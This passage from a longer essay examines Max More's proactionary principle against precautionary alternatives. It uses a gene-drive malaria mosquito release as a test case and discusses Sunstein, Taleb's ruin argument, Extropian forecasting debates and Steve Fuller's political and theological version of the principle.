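The 2008 text is the most detailed list of instructions. More wrote there that the exact wording mattered less than the ideas, which is reasonable for a philosopher but awkward for an official who has to defend a decision in court. In plain words, a regulator would have to answer these questions:

| Sub-principle | Question for the regulator |
|---|---|
| 1. Guard the freedom to innovate | Have the people who want a restriction made their case? |
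| 2. Use best objective methods | How did the experts reach their forecast, and who has tried to refute it? |
| 3. Be comprehensive | What else could we do, including nothing, and what would each option cost? |
| 4. Embrace input | Who might gain or lose, and have we heard from them? |
| 5. Simplify | Would a simpler method do as well? |
| 6. Prioritize and triage | Which side effects should we deal with first? |
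| 7. Apply measures proportionally | Is serious harm likely enough to justify a restriction, and what is the narrowest one that would work? |
| 8. Respect diversity in values | Can people make this choice for themselves? |
| 9. Treat symmetrically | Would we judge the risk in the same way if it came from nature? |
| 10. Revisit and refresh | When will we look at this again, and will there still be time to correct a mistake? |

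Most of these are questions a good regulator would ask anyway. The devil's advocate is a less common idea. Max More complained that people in companies and agencies build their charts, make their case and go ahead without appointing anyone to argue the other side.

The sixth item is harder to follow. More told decision-makers to prefer the measure with the highest "expectation value", which normally means the best average result, weighted by probability. But he said they should find it by putting more certain threats before less certain ones, which can give a different answer. Suppose a regulator can remove either a threat that is certain to kill ten people or one with a 1 per cent chance of killing 10,000. Removing the second has the higher expected value, because it would kill a hundred people on average, but More's ordering puts the first threat ahead because it is more certain.

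The seventh item is the central test. A regulator may consider a restriction only if the possible harm has "significant probability and severity". If the activity also brings benefits, she discounts the harm according to how easily people could adapt to it. Making the discount depend on benefits is odd, because a village's ability to cope with a flood does not depend on how much electricity the dam produces. Any restriction must be proportionate to the remaining harm and no broader than it needs to be to work.

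### A mosquito that spreads its own genes

Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, according to World Health Organization figures in UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*. Africa bore most of the burden, and four closely related mosquito species transmit most of the disease there.

A gene drive is a piece of engineered DNA that nearly all of a mosquito's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half. Target Malaria, a research consortium led from Imperial College London and Oxford, has built one that disrupts a gene females need in order to reproduce. According to NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations*, modified males would mate with wild females and pass the change on, and after some generations so few females could lay eggs that the population would collapse. This has worked in large laboratory cages. Nobody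 has released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild, but Target Malaria hopes to hold field trials in an African country by 2030.

Suppose it applies to a government for permission to release them. This case is fairly favourable to More because the benefit is large and the drive would not threaten humanity's survival. The absence of that threat means the case avoids Yudkowsky's objection to the November draft, made in the thread *The Proactionary Principle*, that the draft's trade-offs suited medicines but not risks of extinction.

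### What would Wingspread require?

The regulator would first ask whether the release threatened health or the environment. It does, because animals that eat the mosquitoes might go hungry, or another insect might move in and carry a different disease. Federica Bernardini, who works on the project at Imperial, says environmental studies suggest that these mosquitoes are not keystone species (species on which many others depend). This is reassuring but not proof, so the regulator should still take precautions, and Target Malaria must supply the evidence.

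The result depends on the standard of proof, which the Wingspread participants left open. If Target Malaria only had to show that the mosquitoes were reasonably safe, cage experiments, surveys and models might justify a small trial. If it had to prove them harmless, it could never get permission, because it could not study them in the wild without releasing some.

The burden of proof does not cover malaria deaths, since malaria is not an activity with a proponent. But the regulator would still have to consider them under the statement's closing sentence about alternatives, because taking no action means leaving the disease to the existing programmes. A regulator who used only the two sentences More quoted might not examine that option.

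### What would the 2008 text require?

Here the opponents must make their case first. Ali Tapsoba, who represents a coalition in Burkina Faso that monitors biotechnology, wants a moratorium on the research because reducing the number of mosquitoes could affect the environment unpredictably. Under More's rule this objection would not be enough, because Tapsoba names no particular harm and gives no reason to think one likely. He could fairly reply that his group has no laboratory and that the evidence he lacks would have to come from a release he opposes.

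More did not say how strong the proof must be, or whether the burden also applies to laws already in force. In Uganda, two public bodies had to approve the import of a modified strain, even though it contained no gene drive. Somebody has to justify that requirement if it counts as a restriction, but if it counts as the starting point, Target Malaria still has to prove its case, much as it would under Wingspread.

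The regulator would next need forecasts from disinterested experts. These experts may be hard to find because, according to NewsGhana's *Inside the science*, only a few researchers in the world know how to make such mosquitoes, and much of the evidence about the drive comes from Target Malaria itself. A devil's advocate would help, and could argue that another species will take the mosquitoes' place or that the mosquitoes will evolve resistance to the drive. A second advocate could argue against refusing.

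Then the regulator must compare the alternatives, which requires an estimate of what would happen without the drive. The evidence on this is mixed:

- In Burkina Faso, reported malaria deaths fell from about 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). (The article puts the fall among children under five at almost 60 per cent, but its own figures, from over 2,200 to about 1,300, give about 40.) No drive was in use, so a country can make rapid progress without one, though a single year may also reflect the weather or changes in reporting.
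- In southern Africa, cases have risen over the past two years. allAfrica's *Climate Change and Funding Cuts Threaten Malaria Targets* attributes the trouble to floods, resistance to drugs and insecticides, and the sudden end of American funding in 2025. The Global Fund, which pays for much of the work against malaria, has cut its country allocations for 2026–28 by 18 per cent on average.

Delaying the gene drive will cause fewer additional deaths if the first pattern spreads than if the second does. Suppose the drive has an even chance of working and would eventually prevent a quarter of malaria deaths. With deaths at the 2024 level, each year's delay would lead to about 76,000 more deaths on average. More's text requires an estimate of this kind. This is an advantage over the Wingspread wording, which mentions alternatives but not the harm caused by delay. The estimate must also include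 indirect effects. For example, people might stop using bed nets if malaria became rare, and would then be badly exposed if the drive failed.

More wanted natural and technological risks judged on the same basis, so the regulator would have to count malaria's victims in full even though the disease is natural. The same rule works against the gene drive in one respect. If a new disease were about to wipe out a common African insect, ecologists would want to know what else might die, and they should ask the same question when the cause is a laboratory.

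### How likely is "significant"?

The regulator applies the test for a restriction only at this stage. Suppose ecologists think there is a 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) that the release will do serious and lasting damage to fisheries or farmland. Two regulators could both follow the text and reach different results, because one who thinks "significant" means at least 5 per cent cannot restrict the release at all, while one who sets the threshold at 1 per cent can go on to consider measures.

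The severity of a harm does not help decision-makers, because Max More required a harm to be both significantly probable and significantly severe, without saying that a worse harm needs a lower probability. A regulator might sensibly accept a lower probability for a famine, but she would be using her own judgement. More's 2013 chapter adds that greater uncertainty gives "less justification" for "major policy changes", but this does not make the principle clearer, because a government could take it as a reason against either a ban or a first release.

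If the risk does count as significant, the regulator has several options short of a ban:

- She could approve a trial in one isolated place, such as an island, before any release on the mainland. Target Malaria already works in stages, from small cages to larger indoor enclosures, so this would be a natural next step.
- She could ask for a modified strain without a drive first. Its genes would not spread themselves, so scientists could study how the insects behave with much less risk of a permanent change.
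- She could wait for a drive that removes itself. Roberts, in *A Single Genetic Tweak Stops Mosquitoes from Spreading Malaria*, describes a "phantom" drive that spreads a natural gene variant and can then disappear. It blocks the parasite without reducing the number of mosquitoes, though the variant itself would presumably remain. The researchers drew on a variant found in *Anopheles stephensi*, which is not one of the four species Target Malaria wants to control, so this option might take years.
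- She could require monitoring, and money set aside for compensation. The 2013 text supports this more directly than the 2008 one.

Her priorities conflict when she chooses among these measures. Malaria is an immediate and proven threat, and More put such threats before remote and hypothetical ones. But he also put irreversible effects before temporary ones, and the loss of a species might be irreversible. He gave no rule for cases where the uncertain harm is the permanent one. The list also doesn't determine whether to release the mosquitoes at all.

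The review clause may give a decision-maker more guidance than that list does. Max More wanted decisions reviewed "soon enough to take effective and affordable corrective action". A regulator can reverse a refusal the following year, but once a gene drive has spread across a region, she might have no affordable way to remove it. To comply, she would have to schedule reviews before the release and between the stages of a trial. This is a good argument for starting on an island, and it rests on wording that More added only in 2008.

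### Who decides?

More wrote for "decision makers" without saying who they should be. This matters less for a medicine, because patients can make their own trade-offs, as More wanted "whenever feasible". But a family cannot refuse a gene drive that reaches its village, so somebody has to decide for everyone there. More asked only that the process be open to the people affected, and did not give them a vote or a veto.

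Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's public health agency, said in a report relayed by UA.News that African countries should assess the evidence independently, own the data and make the final decision. Burkina Faso used that power when it suspended Target Malaria's work in August 2025 and later ended the project, citing biosafety, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Under More's rule, a biosafety objection would need evidence of a likely and serious harm, and limited impact would be a reason to expect less from the gene drive but not to forbid it. Sovereignty fits none of the ten items, unless a government counts it as one of the values people hold. Yet it may be the most important of the three reasons, because people who had the drive imposed on them from abroad would have grounds for complaint even if it worked.

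The regulator's own interests are another difficulty, as Hal Finney pointed out in the thread *The Proactionary Principle* within hours of the November draft. An official may lose her career for approving something harmful but gets little or no reward for approving something useful, so she will tend to overestimate risks even under a policy meant to be neutral. Malaria fits this well, because few people would blame her for deaths that were already happening. Finney imagined letting regulators profit from the benefits of what they approved and pay for the harm. He offered this only as a toy example, and the harm from a gene drive might not appear until after the official had retired.

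Even a well-motivated regulator has authority in only one country. Target Malaria is now studying mosquitoes and consulting communities in Ghana, which borders Burkina Faso. If Ghana approved a release and Burkina Faso still objected, the mosquitoes could cross the border, and both governments could claim to have followed the 2008 text.

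## Does the proactionary principle avoid the faults it finds in precaution?

In *The Proactionary Principle*, Max More justified his new principle by listing six faults in the precautionary principle. He argued that it leads people to assume the worst, neglect known dangers, treat regulation as harmless and ignore the benefits of technology, and that it puts the burden of proof on the wrong people and departs from the common law. He applied all six criticisms to every version of the precautionary principle, but most fit only the strong versions, and some also count against his own principle.

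### Which versions do the objections hit?

Max More thought that supporters of precaution imagine a project's worst case and assume that refraining from it would do no harm. Some campaigners did reason this way. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) quotes a declaration from a European conference on the seas, under which "even a small amount of doubt" is enough to stop an activity whose worst case is serious. But the Rio Declaration doesn't require anyone to assume the worst case, and the European Commission told officials to get a scientific evaluation first.

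Max More's complaint about known dangers also applies to weak versions of the precautionary principle. He wanted governments to spend their limited resources on established threats, such as infection and hunger, before hypothetical ones. The Rio Declaration's rule doesn't rank threats, so a government could follow it and still spend too much on a remote danger. This is an omission rather than a bias against technology. More's ranking has a drawback too, because proven dangers usually start out as suspected ones. An agency that always dealt with proven harms first would have been slow to act on asbestos.

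More's best objection is that restrictions can do harm. He pointed out that richer countries tend to be healthier, so rules that slow the economy may cause deaths, though the correlation doesn't show how many deaths any particular rule causes. His objection is a serious problem for the two Wingspread sentences he quoted, which mention threats from an activity but not threats from the precaution. The Commission's version avoids the problem by requiring officials to examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. Rio's rule only partly avoids it, because "cost-effective" can mean only the cheapest way to prevent a harm, even if the benefits lost are larger than the harm. The same goes for More's complaint that precaution ignores the benefits of technology.

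More's argument about the common law is less convincing. He compared precaution to a preliminary injunction (a court order that stops someone from acting before a full trial) issued without a court. Wingspread lacks some of the protections that judges provide. In American federal courts, for example, a party who wants such an order usually has to put up money in case the order turns out to be wrong. But the injunction is part of the legal tradition More admired, and judges consider whether the threatened harm would be irreparable, so on irreversible harm the courts are closer to Rio than he allowed.

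More's claim that every version is skewed against progress therefore fails. Even manufacturers could accept some versions. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) note in *Five charges against the precautionary principle* that by 1999 the European chemical industry's council had moved to a version that only limits which arguments people may use. They call such versions "argumentative" and those that tell people what to do "prescriptive". Rio's rule is argumentative in this sense.

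### Were Alar and chlorine good examples?

More wrote that the apple spray Alar left the market in 1989 after "misinformed public clamor" about cancer. The clamour was real, and it followed a CBS television report in February 1989. The report relied on an environmental group's estimate of the risk to children, which was much higher than the government's.

But the Environmental Protection Agency had been worried about Alar before the broadcast. In 1985 it proposed banning Alar on food, then backed off when its scientific advisers criticised the evidence. In early February 1989 it announced that it would move to ban the spray, because new tests of a chemical that forms when Alar breaks down had found tumours in mice. The manufacturer stopped selling Alar for food crops in June, before the agency had finished the ban.

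The public probably overreacted, but Alar is a poor example of the precautionary principle. Alar's manufacturer withdrew it, and the pesticide law at the time required the agency to weigh a product's risks against its economic benefits, much as More wanted.

Chlorine is a worse example. More quoted Elizabeth Whelan's claim that campaigners had used the precautionary principle to ban "a health-enhancing chemical like chlorine", but no government appears to have banned it. Greenpeace did campaign against industrial chlorine, and in 1992 a joint American and Canadian commission on the Great Lakes recommended phasing it out as a raw material for industry, but neither government agreed. Many governments did ban particular chlorine compounds, such as DDT and PCBs, after scientists had found that they build up in animals.

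Critics of precaution often cite Peru, where cholera killed thousands of people in 1991. They say officials had stopped chlorinating water because American research linked the by-products to cancer. Joel Tickner and Tami Gouveia-Vigeant examined the case in 2005 and mostly blamed a neglected water system. The story is therefore at least disputed, though Tickner was not neutral, since he had co-edited the book that came out of the Wingspread conference.

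More made a stronger argument when he imagined how history would have gone under the strictest version of the precautionary principle. Nobody could have proved that chlorinated water was completely harmless, and cities that waited for proof would have continued to suffer from typhoid. This is a good argument against demanding proof of no harm, but none of the main official texts on precaution demanded it.

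### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

Max More thought that precaution led in the wrong direction, but Cass Sunstein argued that the strong version "leads in no direction at all". The strong version, as he defined it, requires regulation whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive.

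Suppose a modified crop might harm wildlife, but people might go hungry without it. The strong rule forbids planting the crop because of the risk to wildlife and forbids banning it because of the risk of hunger. Planting half as much would involve some of both risks, so the rule forbids that too.

If Sunstein is right, the bias that More complained about cannot come from the principle itself. It comes from people who apply it to some risks and overlook others. Sunstein gave five reasons why they do this:

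- People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so a drug's side effects bother them more than the cures they miss without it.
- They tend to believe that nature is benign.
- They notice dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, and overlook heatwaves.
- They think about how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is.
- They look at one problem at a time and miss the wider effects of solving it.

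Governments seem to be selective in this way. Sunstein cites a comparison in which Europe was more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease.

Sunstein judged weak precaution less harshly than More did. He considered it a truism, but a useful one, because nearly a fifth of Americans had told pollsters that costly steps against global warming should wait until people were sure it was a problem.

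Sandin and his colleagues had already answered a similar charge. Some critics had argued that taking tomorrow off might conceivably start a world war, so a precautionary person could neither take the day off nor go to work. Sandin's group replied that precaution requires some evidence of a possible hazard, and that they had found no authoritative version without this requirement. They also suggested ignoring risks below a minimum probability, which would let a regulator disregard a hypothetical food colouring with a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of giving someone cancer over a lifetime. Supporters of precaution would set that minimum lower than other people would.

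This deals with the silly cases but not with the modified crop, where both risks are real. They argued that precaution adds to risk only when people frame a decision too narrowly, and that any rule fails when they do. That is true, but someone who frames the decision widely will see risks on both sides and still need a way to choose. Martin Peterson, who co-wrote the paper, later opposed this use of the principle in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, a later paper that questions his argument, reports that he still thought precaution could guide what people believe.

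In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended maximin, the rule of picking the option with the best worst case, but only under certain conditions. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes, they must care fairly little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options must have possible outcomes they could not accept. The outcomes considered must also be realistic, which excludes far-fetched ones such as a day off leading to a war.

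Gardiner's rule fits some environmental decisions well, but an extropian would say it doesn't fit Joy's proposal. Relinquishment would mean accepting death from old age, which More already counted as a catastrophe. Someone content with a normal lifespan could apply Gardiner's rule and agree with Joy. So the rule is coherent, but people with different values will disagree about when to use it.

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, gave a more general answer to Sunstein in his 2014 book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. In his account, each version of the principle specifies a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a response. A regulator may use a version to justify a restriction only if that version does not also rule out the restriction. If several measures pass this test, the regulator should choose the least costly.

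In the case of the malaria mosquitoes, a precautionary rule fails Steel's test if it accepts a plausible route to serious harm as enough evidence. The rule would then forbid the release, because it might damage an ecosystem, and also forbid a ban, because malaria would go on killing people. The regulator therefore has to change the standard. If she requires well-established harm, only malaria qualifies, so the rule supports releasing the mosquitoes, provided there is good evidence they would work. A precautionary rule can therefore support a new technology, although More thought such rules were inherently biased against new technologies.

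### Who benefits from ignorance under More's rule?

Max More called it illegitimate to make innovators prove that their products are safe, but his own principle makes their opponents prove danger. When nobody knows whether a product is dangerous, the innovator therefore wins under More's rule but loses under the Wingspread Statement. He also complained that the word "precautionary" made one side of the argument sound better, but his choice of "proactionary" did the same for the other side.

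More had some reasons for putting the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. People are normally free to act unless someone can justify stopping them, and opponents could otherwise demand proof indefinitely. But the burden also affects who looks for evidence. A company usually knows more about its product than anyone else and can study it more cheaply. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends putting the burden on companies partly because it gives them a reason to research the risks. Under More's rule, a company that suspects a problem may do better not to investigate, since its critics need the evidence and it does not.

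Max More could reply that the company might still face a lawsuit, and that from July 2005 he expected developers to assess their own technologies. Both points help his case when the product is a pesticide, but not when an accident could be so destructive that no one would be left to sue.

Steel also thought that a decision rule should not let scientific uncertainty block action against a serious threat. More's rule fails that test because it gives opponents of an untried technology a burden of proof that may be just as impossible to meet as the one he objected to placing on innovators.

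Placing the burden of proof on either a technology's proponents or its opponents favours one side, and the better choice depends on which mistakes people can correct. A government can withdraw a food colouring that it wrongly approved, but it cannot recall a replicator that has spread across the world. Max More's proactionary principle assigns the burden of proof the same way in both cases.

### One chance in a thousand

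Max More allowed a regulator to consider a restriction only if the possible harm had both significant probability and significant severity. Suppose a new machine has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people alive. On average that is eight million deaths, or about thirteen years of malaria deaths at the 2024 rate. The harm is severe, but many people would not call one chance in a thousand significant.

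The table compares this machine with an ordinary drug and with an example from Sunstein, assuming that a probability has to reach 1 per cent to be significant. (More gave no figure.)

| Hazard | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Average deaths | Could the regulator consider a restriction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect of a drug | 50% | 1,000 | 500 | Yes |
| Sunstein's example | 0.001% | 100,000 | 1 | No |
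| The machine | 0.1% | 8 billion | 8 million | No |

Sunstein, who opposed strong precaution, thought even the hazard in the second row deserved "extremely serious attention". The machine would kill eight million times as many people on average as the drug, yet under More's test the regulator could restrict only the drug.

This conflicts with the rest of More's text. His opening statement in 2004 favoured measures with "a high expectation value". Suppose banning the machine would remove the whole risk, but a million people would die for lack of cures the ban prevented. The ban would then save seven million lives on average and have the highest expected value, but the regulator could not consider it. The common law, which More claimed to prefer, also gives a different answer, because Learned Hand's formula, B < P × L, has no minimum probability.

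More's rankings make the problem worse. He ranked immediate threats above distant ones and proven threats above hypothetical ones, and the machine's danger might be both distant and hypothetical. In version 1.2 of *The Proactionary Principle*, from July 2005, the preference for proven threats was a separate rule. In the text he posted that November, it was part of a list for choosing among measures against side effects. This change narrowed the rule's scope a little but kept the probability test.

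The best defence of More relies on another item in the same list, the priority for irreversible effects. Extinction is completely irreversible, so a sympathetic reader could say that whether a chance is "significant" depends on what is at stake. Few people would board a plane with a one in a thousand chance of crashing, although the same chance of rain would not be significant. More also gave less weight to harms that people could adapt to. Nobody can adapt to extinction, so the machine's potential harm would keep its full weight.

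This reading is sensible, and More might well have accepted it, but it isn't what he wrote. The words about irreversible harm help a regulator choose among measures, but she can't choose a restriction until the danger has passed the probability test. The same item puts more certain threats before less certain ones, which also counts against this reading. More could have fixed this by requiring the product of probability and severity to be significant, but in 2008 he still required each to be significant.

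The burden of proof would remain a problem even then. Opponents of the machine would have to show that the chance of disaster was 0.1 per cent, and they could not do so by counting past disasters, because there are none. The cut-off suggested by Sandin and colleagues helps here, since a regulator only has to decide whether the probability is below a certain level. But someone still has to bear the burden of proof. When nobody knows whether the risk is below 0.1 per cent, the machine is stopped if the developer must show that it is below that level, but allowed if critics must show that it is above it.

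### Could anyone make the forecasts?

When More posted his draft on 8 November 2005, Hal Finney questioned whether anyone could make the forecasts it required. In the thread *The Proactionary Principle*, he welcomed the principle as a much better foundation than precaution. But he thought it relied on what psychologists call the inside view, in which forecasters study the details of a case and imagine how it might develop. In the outside view, they ignore most of those details and look at how similar cases turned out.

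List members had discussed this a month earlier, when Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, quoted a review of research by Daniel Kahneman and others that found the outside view much more likely to be realistic. Hanson wondered whether extropians overestimated technical change because they imagined how an invention might come about instead of checking how long similar ones had taken. Freitas's forecast of medical nanorobots within ten or twenty years is a good example of this danger.

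More already knew about the problem. In the same October discussion, he posted articles he had written for businesses, recommending the outside view (More 2005, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*). He also recommended "premortems", which encourage planners to check their assumptions before a project can fail. His November draft calls for devil's advocates and review panels but mentions neither method, although he had been recommending both to companies since 2004. The 2008 text calls for the best-validated methods, which might include them.

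The outside view needs similar cases, however. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, denied that there were any for the arrival of artificial intelligence, and warned that people tend to choose an analogy after deciding what answer they want. Hanson suggested looking at past predictions of events that forecasters had called unprecedented. This would make most people less confident about dates, but it is much less useful for estimating the chance of extinction, because everyone who checks the record belongs to a species that has survived so far.

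Finney noted that the two sides had not reached a consensus. He also mentioned an odd finding that business executives make two errors that may roughly cancel out. They avoid risk because a failure can end their careers, but imagined scenarios make them too optimistic. Nobody should count on these errors cancelling out in decisions about a replicator.

He wanted research into better methods, including betting markets on future events, structured surveys of experts and "science courts". These could improve forecasts about crops or medicines, but a betting market would work poorly for predicting extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings if it happened.

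Yudkowsky replied to Finney within two hours, in the same thread, *The Proactionary Principle*. He argued that people use cost-benefit analysis to calm their anxiety and avoid blame, which is much easier than avoiding a catastrophe. He was partly criticising himself, because he had once written a careful analysis of AI risks and later realised that it would not have saved anyone. In his view, a person can always analyse a risk by putting numbers on his ignorance, but surviving it may require knowledge he doesn't have.

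This counts against every procedure, including a precautionary one. An official could follow Wingspread to the letter and still miss the danger that matters.

Yudkowsky accepted More's proactionary principle for medicines. He wrote that it would occasionally kill a few thousand people "loudly, visibly", while the precautionary principle killed many more silently. Humanity survives 55 million deaths a year, so it can trade some lives against others. But he also called More's principle "the creed of someone who can never really be hurt", and compared the human species to a person who doesn't age but can still die in an accident. Such a person will eventually die in one unless the period of danger is short.

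### The argument from ruin

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, developed a similar argument with four colleagues in a 2014 paper on precaution and modified crops. They defined ruin as a loss from which nobody can recover. If people take a risk of ruin p each year, their chance of surviving n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the chance of ruin is 0.1 per cent each year, it is about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. If the annual risk never falls, ruin is eventually almost certain. Taleb and his colleagues concluded that ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not apply to ruin, and that anyone proposing an activity that might spread severe harm around the world should have to show that it is almost certainly safe.

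They wanted this rule only for dangers that could spread globally. A nuclear accident can be terrible, but they thought its damage was mostly local, so people could manage it by ordinary methods. They saw modified crops differently because the plants reproduce and farmers grow them around the world.

The formula depends on people taking the risk repeatedly. A single use of the machine has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction, however long people wait afterwards. Taleb's side can reply that a society which accepts one such risk will probably accept the next. That is a good reason to judge the whole policy and not just each decision, but it doesn't make ruin certain. If the yearly risk starts at 0.1 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the total risk over all future years is about 1 per cent. Yudkowsky allowed for this when he said the period of danger had to be limited and small.

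Putting ruin outside cost-benefit analysis also creates a problem. If ruin is infinitely bad, the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. But refusing a technology may also carry a small chance of ruin, for example if the technology would have stopped a plague or an asteroid. The rule then forbids both choices, as Sunstein said strong precaution does. If ruin is extremely bad but not infinitely so, a calculation of expected value already gives it enormous weight, and one chance in a thousand of losing everyone is a strong reason to stop without any special rule. The paper's better point is practical. Estimates of tiny probabilities are unreliable, and acting on one that is slightly too low could kill everyone.

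Most critics, including Ronald Bailey, attacked the paper's claims about crops. Like More, Bailey thought that any assessment of a technology should count the losses from refusing it. Modified maize barely survives without farmers, so it is hard to see how it could ruin the planet. In 2016 the American National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that food from engineered crops was less safe than other food.

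Taleb and his colleagues also disagreed with More about nature. More wrote that a chemical has the same effects whether it comes from a plant or a factory, which is true. But they were concerned with the risk of destroying the world, and argued that natural things have a long record of not doing so, while a new organism has none. That record is some evidence that natural things are unlikely to cause extinction, though they can still kill individuals, as malaria does. More's rule that people should treat natural and technological risks alike does not account for this evidence.

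Their division between local and global harm would repair much of More's principle. For a drug or an apple spray, the burden of proof could stay where More put it. For a machine that can copy itself in the wild, the developer would have to prove it safe. Foresight's drafters made a similar distinction in 2000, prohibiting such machines and letting the rest of nanotechnology go ahead. The dispute over crops shows that people will disagree about where the line falls, but there is little doubt that Joy's replicators threaten global harm.

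## What did Steve Fuller and other academics make of the principle?

Max More wrote the proactionary principle for people who had to decide about a particular technology. Steve Fuller, an American-born sociologist and philosopher at the University of Warwick, turned it into a political ideology. For some years he was almost the only academic to take it up. Holbrook and Briggle (2013) noted in *Knowing and acting* that hardly anyone else outside transhumanism had written about it.

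Fuller works in social epistemology, the study of how societies produce knowledge, including who does research, who pays for it and whose findings people trust. He has said that he wanted to recover a philosophy of how science ought to work when historians and sociologists had turned to describing how it did work. That is probably why a rule about risk interested him, since whoever decides how dangerous an experiment may be also decides what people can find out.

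### Would attitudes to risk replace left and right?

Fuller presented his version of the principle in a 2012 journal paper and in a newspaper essay that May, just after a French presidential election. The essay, Project Syndicate's *The Future of Ideological Conflict*, traced the terms left and right to the seating in the National Assembly after the revolution of 1789, where supporters of the king and the Church sat to the president's right and their opponents to his left. Fuller expected attitudes to risk to become the new basis for this division in the twenty-first century.

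Fuller (2012) argued that the right and the left would each split. The right's traditionalists and the left's communitarians would form a precautionary pole, and the right's libertarians and the left's technocrats would form a proactionary one. He called the precautionary pole "down" because it would be grounded in the earth, and the proactionary pole "up" because it would look to the heavens. The futurist FM-2030 had already written of "Up-Wingers" in the 1970s, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One*.

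The extropians' history partly supports Fuller. The alliance of environmentalists and religious opponents of abortion that worried Ronald Bailey in 2001 crossed the old political lines, and transhumanism included both More and James Hughes. Some opponents also accepted the new division. The philosopher Rupert Read, one of Taleb's co-authors on precaution and ruin, wrote of a struggle between precaution and a "Promethean" side, and named Fuller among those who represented the Promethean side ably.

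But More and Hughes still disagreed about who should control technology, a dispute close to the old quarrel between right and left. David and Meredith (2016), in *Book Review Symposium*, were sceptical of the new axis and pointed out that the left had always had both romantics and technocrats. They thought that promises of growth had often weakened calls for redistribution, but that only an end to scarcity would abolish the old division.

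People also change sides from one technology to the next. Holbrook and Briggle gave the example of the Sierra Club, an American environmental group that is cautious about fracking (forcing fluid into rock to release oil or gas) but keen on solar and wind power. A libertarian might be just as cautious about fracking if it threatened his own property. Attitudes to risk may depend too much on the particular risk to unite a political party.

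### What is a human being for?

Fuller thought such cases reflected a deeper disagreement about what human beings are for. In emails that Briggle, Fuller and colleagues (2013) published as *Exchange on Holbrook and Briggle's "Knowing and Acting"*, he wrote that precautionary people see humanity as part of a larger whole called nature. Proactionary people, in his account, think nature is meaningless until humans use it for their own ends, and they want to get as far from their biological origins as they can. He added that some of them would accept the long-term degradation of the Earth and concentrate on colonising space.

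People surpass themselves by taking risks. Fuller (2014), in *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State*, credited More with the claim that calculated risk-taking is what raises humans above other creatures. More's opening statement is weaker, and says only that the freedom to innovate is highly valuable and even critical to humanity. (Fuller also wrote that the report by Bush's bioethics council that provoked More had recommended suspending federal money for stem cell research. *Beyond Therapy* made no such recommendation, and Bush had announced his own limits on that money in August 2001, before the council existed.)

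Fuller compared humanity to a seasoned gambler who keeps raising the stakes but "loses affordably". But a gambler who keeps raising the stakes will eventually face a loss he can't afford unless he has a rule that limits his bets, and the proactionary principle includes no such rule.

Answering one of Fuller's two questions also doesn't settle the other. Bostrom, for example, is "up" about what people should become but much closer to "down" about risk. He hopes for a posthuman future as much as Fuller does, but he puts safety first because an early disaster would prevent that future.

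Fuller meant his talk of gods fairly literally. He is a Christian, and in 2005 he testified in an American court for a school board that wanted pupils to hear about intelligent design, the claim that living things show the work of a designer. He and Veronika Lipińska, who was in Warwick's law department, developed the theology in *The proactionary imperative* (2014), which has a chapter on "the art of God-playing".

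Fuller and Lipinska's argument starts from the belief that God made people in his own image. According to *God's a Hedge fund Manager, and I'm a Lab Rat*, a critical review on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, they drew on the medieval theologian Duns Scotus, who narrowed the gap between human and divine characteristics. Scalambrino (2014), in *Steve Fuller, Veronika Lipinska*, explains their term "theomimesis", or the imitation of God. Its strong form is the view that human intelligence differs from God's only in degree, so people can hope to understand creation, take it over and improve it, beginning with themselves.

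More had worried that faith makes people passive, but Fuller's God leaves the work to them. Still, an atheist has no reason to accept the argument, and David and Meredith showed that a believer need not accept it either. Christians have also imagined God as a clockmaker, or as living in a natural world that people must look after. Since believers can choose among several models, none of them is an imperative. A later paper, *After the Gold Rush* (2018), criticizes the whole turn in Fuller's work as a retreat from a social epistemology based on nature and material causes.

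### From a freedom to a duty

Max More defended people's freedom to experiment. Fuller told an interviewer in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two* that he and Lipińska were also open to the idea that citizens have a "right" or a "duty" to be active in science.

He had two arguments for this. In the book, he and Lipińska worried that a state that always considers who might be harmed before who might benefit will shield people from opportunities for a much better life. This supports a right to take part in research, which a person could decline to use. The argument for a duty is in the welfare-state essay, where Fuller wrote that people owe a debt to their ancestors, whose risky and often violent experiments made the present possible, and that people should repay it by taking comparable risks, with better monitoring and compensation.

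The debt may well be real, but it is unclear why people should repay it in this way. Many of those who suffered in past experiments never volunteered, and one could honour them by making sure nobody suffers like that again. The British philosopher John Harris had made a more modest case in 2005, arguing that people who benefit from medical research ought to do their share. His clearest examples carried little risk, such as giving samples to a biobank. Fuller wanted people to accept greater risks over time, and proposed to measure progress by how freely and knowledgeably they did so.

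"Freely" suggests that Fuller was not thinking of conscription. In a *Guardian* essay, also called *The Proactionary Principle*, he discussed a practical, voluntary scheme. Ships with laboratories would float just outside a country's territorial waters, and vetted people would sign private contracts to take part in experiments that review boards on land would probably reject. He added that all results, good or bad, should be public.

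This might work for a risky treatment that endangers only the person who takes it, but it would not help people on shore if an experiment produced an infectious disease.

### A welfare state for risk-takers

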